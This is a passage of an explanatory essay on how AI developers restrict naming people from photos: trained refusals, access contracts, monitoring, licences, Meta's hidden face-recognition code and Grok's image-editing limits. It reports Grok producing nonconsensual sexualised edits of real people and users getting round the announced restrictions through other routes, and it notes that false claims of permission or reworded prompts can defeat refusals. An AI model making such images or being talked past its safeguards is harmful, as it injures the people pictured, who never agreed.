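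A model trained to refuse will accept permission to answer only if the developer trained it to do so. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) prints a system prompt adapted from Be My AI's. The prompt states that the model is assisting a blind person, allows it to describe adult content and requires it to transcribe any text on request. A similar line could permit full descriptions of faces. For that to work reliably, the training examples must pair system prompts that grant permission with the fuller answer. They should also pair users' mere claims of permission with the usual refusal. Otherwise the model may ignore a genuine exception or grant one to anyone who asks.

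Permission doesn't help if the model lacks the capability. A newsroom entitled to identify a politician would still need another tool, such as a face gallery limited to politicians. For families, a gallery may be the better solution. The newly married man on AppleVis wished he could train the app to recognise particular people, and a few photos of relatives who had agreed would be enough for that. The DeepLearning.AI article says wearable devices such as Envision Glasses already identify specific faces.

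### The case for a blanket rule

A company that bans naming anyone from their face doesn't have to decide who is a public figure. A president obviously is one, but a local councillor, a former child actor or the victim of a notorious crime is harder to classify, and people's status changes. In 2023 OpenAI left open whether its models should name even Alan Turing, a computing pioneer who died in 1954.

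The company could instead let famous people opt out of being recognized. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that Google offered such an opt-out for its celebrity-recognition tool and that OpenAI was considering one. Somebody would still have to decide who goes on the list, and people would have to find out they were on it before they could opt out.

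A blanket rule also can't be bypassed with a false story. If typing "I'm blind" or "She's my daughter" were enough to get the name of someone in a photo, a stalker would type it. Refusing everyone is unfair to users who are telling the truth, but it means the privacy of the person in the photo doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

Both arguments are about naming people, and neither justifies refusing to describe a bride's smile to her blind husband. A service can describe a smile without deciding whether the bride is famous or whether the man is really her husband.

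## What do access rules add, and what have companies chosen for products that see?

A company can require customers to explain why they want to identify people before they get the capability, hold them to that purpose by contract, and cut them off if they break the terms. These access rules mean the company doesn't have to take a user's word for their purpose, and they require no change to the model or the picture.

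### Microsoft's application form

In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers of its Face service to apply before using face recognition, including celebrity recognition. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose access. Software that finds faces without recognising them stayed open to everyone.

The approved uses depend on the applicant. A business may use face identification, for example, to catch a blocked user who opens a new account or to find a face in an entertainment archive. Public bodies may also use it to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect the police have already caught. Microsoft now offers the service only to partners and to customers whose accounts it manages, so a developer working alone probably can't get it, even for a worthwhile project.

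Some of the rules are only advice. Microsoft tells customers to "avoid" persistently tracking a person's movements, but it prohibits police from running live face recognition on body-worn cameras. Microsoft also says the service doesn't work on large-scale live camera streams, a technical limit that partly enforces the advice on tracking.

In the 2022 announcement, Microsoft also retired the functions that guessed a person's emotion, gender and age, or detected a smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. It explained that experts do not agree on what emotions are, that the link between expression and feeling varies across regions and groups, and that customers could use such guesses to discriminate. But Microsoft kept the functions for a few accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

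Microsoft could retire trait detection from its Face service because it was a separate function, but a vision-language model has no separate smile detector to remove. By April 2026, approved Azure customers could turn off face blurring and ask a chat model about smiles and facial hair, two of the traits Microsoft had retired from Face.

Microsoft announced its ban on sales to American police earlier, in June 2020, and said it would last until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. Anyone who sets up the Face service must agree to the ban. In 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of Azure OpenAI, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models.

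That change was less strict than it sounded. According to Biometric Update, an earlier version of the terms had barred every customer, including American police, from identifying or verifying people by their faces. The new version singled out American police but seems to have loosened the rules for others. For police elsewhere, it ruled out live recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* suggests this wording may permit fixed cameras, or searching footage later at the station. TechRadar calls this speculation, and Microsoft declined to say why it revised the terms.

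### What a contract can do

Microsoft distinguishes between a suspect in custody and one still at large. The photo may be identical in both cases, so no classifier could enforce this distinction, but Microsoft can enforce it with an application form if the applicant tells the truth.

A contract also settles who is responsible. Microsoft makes customers who process biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone) responsible for notifying the people concerned, getting their consent and deleting the data, as the applicable law requires. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* similarly tells customers that the company expects them to obey the law themselves. If a customer lies about consent, the provider has grounds to close the account, and a regulator knows whom to pursue. Such terms also protect the provider, which is presumably one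 reason providers use them.

Contracts can also allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, let the company exempt a partner from certain rules after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The exemption covers only that partner and that use.

### Enforcement after the fact

OpenAI's record of policy changes shows that until October 2022 developers needed the company's approval to release a product built on its models. In November 2022 OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and reviewing every application would soon have become unmanageable.

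OpenAI's November 2026 policy still requires its advance approval for police, intelligence and national security uses. Companies that resell direct access to its models also need approval, probably because OpenAI would otherwise have little idea who was using the models.

Google also relies on monitoring. Its *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that scan Gemini API traffic, with manual checks on projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Google's examples of what the scan looks for are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, none of which resembles a question like "Who is this?" about a person in a photo.

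Monitoring catches bulk misuse far more reliably than a single bad request. Suppose that a provider notices 1% of forbidden requests and closes the account as soon as it notices one. If detections are independent, the chance that a user has escaped notice after n requests is 0.99ⁿ:

| Forbidden requests | Chance that the provider has noticed none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

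A firm that runs thousands of strangers' faces through the service would lose its account quickly, but a stalker who wants one name would almost always get it, and would still have it if the account were closed afterwards.

The rules also don't bind anyone who never agreed to them. A person who downloads an open-weight model or searches PimEyes has no contract with OpenAI or Microsoft.

Strict terms may also discourage useful scrutiny. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and any attempt to get around its safeguards. Read literally, these terms prohibit an independent programmer from rewording a prompt to see whether the model will name Barack Obama, yet much of the public evidence on how easily refusals fail comes from such tests.

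### What the leading companies publish now

Public rules for general-purpose models vary a good deal. The table is based on Anthropic's guide to image features as of November 2026, OpenAI's policies, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and the licences of two open-weight models.

| Developer | Rule on identifying people | How the developer applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude may not be used to name people in images | The model refuses |
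| OpenAI | No face databases without consent, and no live biometric identification in public | Monitoring and loss of access, alongside trained refusals |
| Google | No use of biometrics without legally required consent, and no tracking without consent | Automated scans and staff review |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No inferring people's identity or private details without the legal right | Licence terms |
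| Alibaba (Qwen3-VL) | None in the licence | None in the licence |

Anthropic has the simplest rule. Its guide makes no exception for public figures and refers developers to the company's usage policy. A refusal trained into the model's weights also applies when developers reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

OpenAI's usage policies set rules for customers, mostly about systems that identify people on a large scale. They also forbid compiling private information about individuals without authorisation, and inferring sensitive attributes from biometric data. They do not mention a person who uploads one photo and asks for a name, although OpenAI has a general ban on attempts to compromise other people's privacy.

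OpenAI covers the model's own behaviour in a separate document, the *Model Spec* (2025). The 27 October version required models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it was available online. OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users could override it. In one example, a model should give the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. The examples in that part of the document involve contact details and none involves a photo, so OpenAI left it to the model whether to treat a name as private.

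On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, but he noticed two changes that matter for photos. The explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. OpenAI also added that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This should mean that a model barred from naming a stranger also may not send the photo to a face search engine and report the result.

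Google's policy has no specific rule against naming someone in a photo. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named public figures when Woolf (2025) tested it, which fits with that policy. Google also allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, so a news archive would have a reasonable case for one.

Google also allows landmark identification. Google Cloud's developer guide *Image understanding* includes sample code that gives Gemini pictures of two landmarks, labelled with their cities, and asks it to name the landmark and city in a third. There is nothing wrong with that, but because Google teaches customers to identify places from pictures, it can't easily treat every such request as suspicious.

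The licence is the only access rule that comes with an open-weight model, and the developer has no logs to check whether anyone obeys it. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't grant rights to the model to companies based in the European Union, though they may use products that others build with it. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The difference between these licences probably has little effect on stalkers, who are unlikely to read them.

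### NameTag

On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put a face-recognition feature, switched off, in the Meta AI app that people already had on their phones to use with the glasses. Meta had added the code over several updates that year. Once active, the feature would alert the wearer when it recognised someone. At the time, Meta was publicly saying that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

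According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, the code had been in the app since January. It turned faces into biometric signatures and stored unrecognised ones on the phone. This suggests the matching would also have happened on the phone rather than on Meta's servers.

The next day Meta updated the app, which was on more than 50 million phones. WIRED examined the update and found that it no longer contained the code libraries explicitly named for face recognition. The following Monday, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report and said it had made no decision about the feature.

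Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credited public outcry. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against face recognition, so they have a reason to favor that explanation. But the one-day gap makes their explanation far more plausible than Meta's.

WIRED found the components inactive, so the switch did hold, but it was a very weak restriction. The code was already on people's phones, so Meta probably needed little more than a change of settings or a routine update to make it work. The company would not have had to train a model or persuade anyone outside Meta. Removing the code did little to prevent the feature's return, because a company that can delete a feature in a day can restore it in a later update.

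WIRED could find NameTag only because the code was in an app that anyone could download and take apart. If the matching had run on Meta's servers, outsiders would have had much less to examine. Matching on the phone is often better for the user's privacy, since the images don't have to leave the device. It protects passers-by less, because their faces would have ended up on a stranger's phone.

### Grok's image editing

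xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to restrict a capability that people were already misusing. Its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X and also has its own website and app, could edit photos of real people. Users asked it to undress women. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found it producing thousands of sexualised images per hour without the consent of the people in them. The French non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and, as DW reported, found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. Most were women, and about 2% appeared to be minors.

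These pictures don't reveal who someone is, but they are relevant because xAI faced the same choice between restricting the model and restricting the product, and because the person harmed was again not the user.

On 9 January 2026, xAI announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This access rule was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, and payment details make a user easier to trace. But whether someone pays is unrelated to why they want an image, and a subscriber could presumably make the same pictures as before.

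The limit also covered less than the announcement implied. According to TechSpot, it stopped free users only when they replied publicly to the Grok account on X. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app, and the separate Grok app was unchanged.

X announced tighter limits on 14 January, saying the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. In countries where such images were illegal, X would also block all users from generating them through Grok on X. The new limits did not fully work either. A Sherwood News reporter without a subscription could still edit an image that Grok had posted, and the next day staff at The Verge could still undress people in photos.

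The announcement did not mention Grok's standalone site. Matthews (2026), in The Washington Times, quoted Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who said he could still upload a photo to that site, ask for the person in a bikini and get the picture. He could also generate nudity there that Grok refused to produce on X. So the limits differed between X and the standalone site, at least in mid-January.

| Where the user reached Grok | After 9 January | After 14 January |
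|---|---|---|
| Public replies to Grok on X | Paying users only | Announced ban on revealing edits of real people |
| Image editing elsewhere on X | Still open to free users | Announced limit to paying users, with blocks in some countries |
| Separate site or app | No change to the app | The website still produced such images |

xAI most likely added restrictions separately to each way of reaching Grok, while the model itself would still produce the restricted images. A classifier on the image generator's output could have covered every route, though it too would have been part of the product wrapper. Refusal training would also have covered every route, but it would have taken longer, and users were producing thousands of images an hour.

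Another weakness of blocking by country is that it depends on where the user is, not on where the person in the photo lives. X said it would apply the block in Britain, among other places, but the block doesn't protect a woman there if the man editing her picture is in a country that allows such images.

The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It may take some time to settle how far the ban applies to a general-purpose tool like Grok. But X's January approach would look risky, since a regulator is unlikely to accept a block on a social network if the same company's separate app still makes the pictures for users in the EU.

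### Which laws favour which placement?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act encourages companies not to scan faces. The law covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photos, so the legal risk starts when software measures a face. Blurring faces before any further analysis reduces that risk, though a company may still worry about how a court would view the software that detects them. Because the law applies in one state, it also encourages companies to use limits they can switch on by region, as Be My Eyes does for its users in Illinois.

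The threat of a lawsuit affects larger companies as well. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that OpenAI held back face recognition in 2023 partly because some places require consent to use biometric data. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* describes two cases, one against OpenAI and one against the app maker Prisma Labs, in which users alleged violations of the Illinois law. Defending such a case can be expensive even if the company wins.

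The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also makes face galleries hard to run lawfully. Companies generally need a person's explicit consent, or another ground listed in the regulation, to process biometric data to identify them. Anyone who adds strangers to a gallery would struggle to establish any of these grounds.

But the GDPR also gives companies a reason to restrict the model itself. People can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a gallery's operator can delete one template in seconds. If the model has memorised the link between a name and a face, the developer has to make it unlearn that link, which damages other abilities and has uncertain results. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who keeps private people's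 names out of the training data therefore has less to explain to regulators later.

The EU AI Act pushes mostly towards access rules, because most of its bans on biometric systems depend on what the user is doing. A company may not infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, though the same inference may be lawful elsewhere. Police may not use live biometric identification in public spaces, except in cases such as a search for an abducted child. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

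A single picture of a face rarely shows a model whether it was taken in an office or on a film set, or whether it will end up in a database, so the provider has to ask the customer. OpenAI's policies closely follow several of the Act's bans but are stricter on live biometric identification in public. The Act's ban applies to law enforcement, while OpenAI's applies to every customer, including a shop that wants to recognise people as they walk past.
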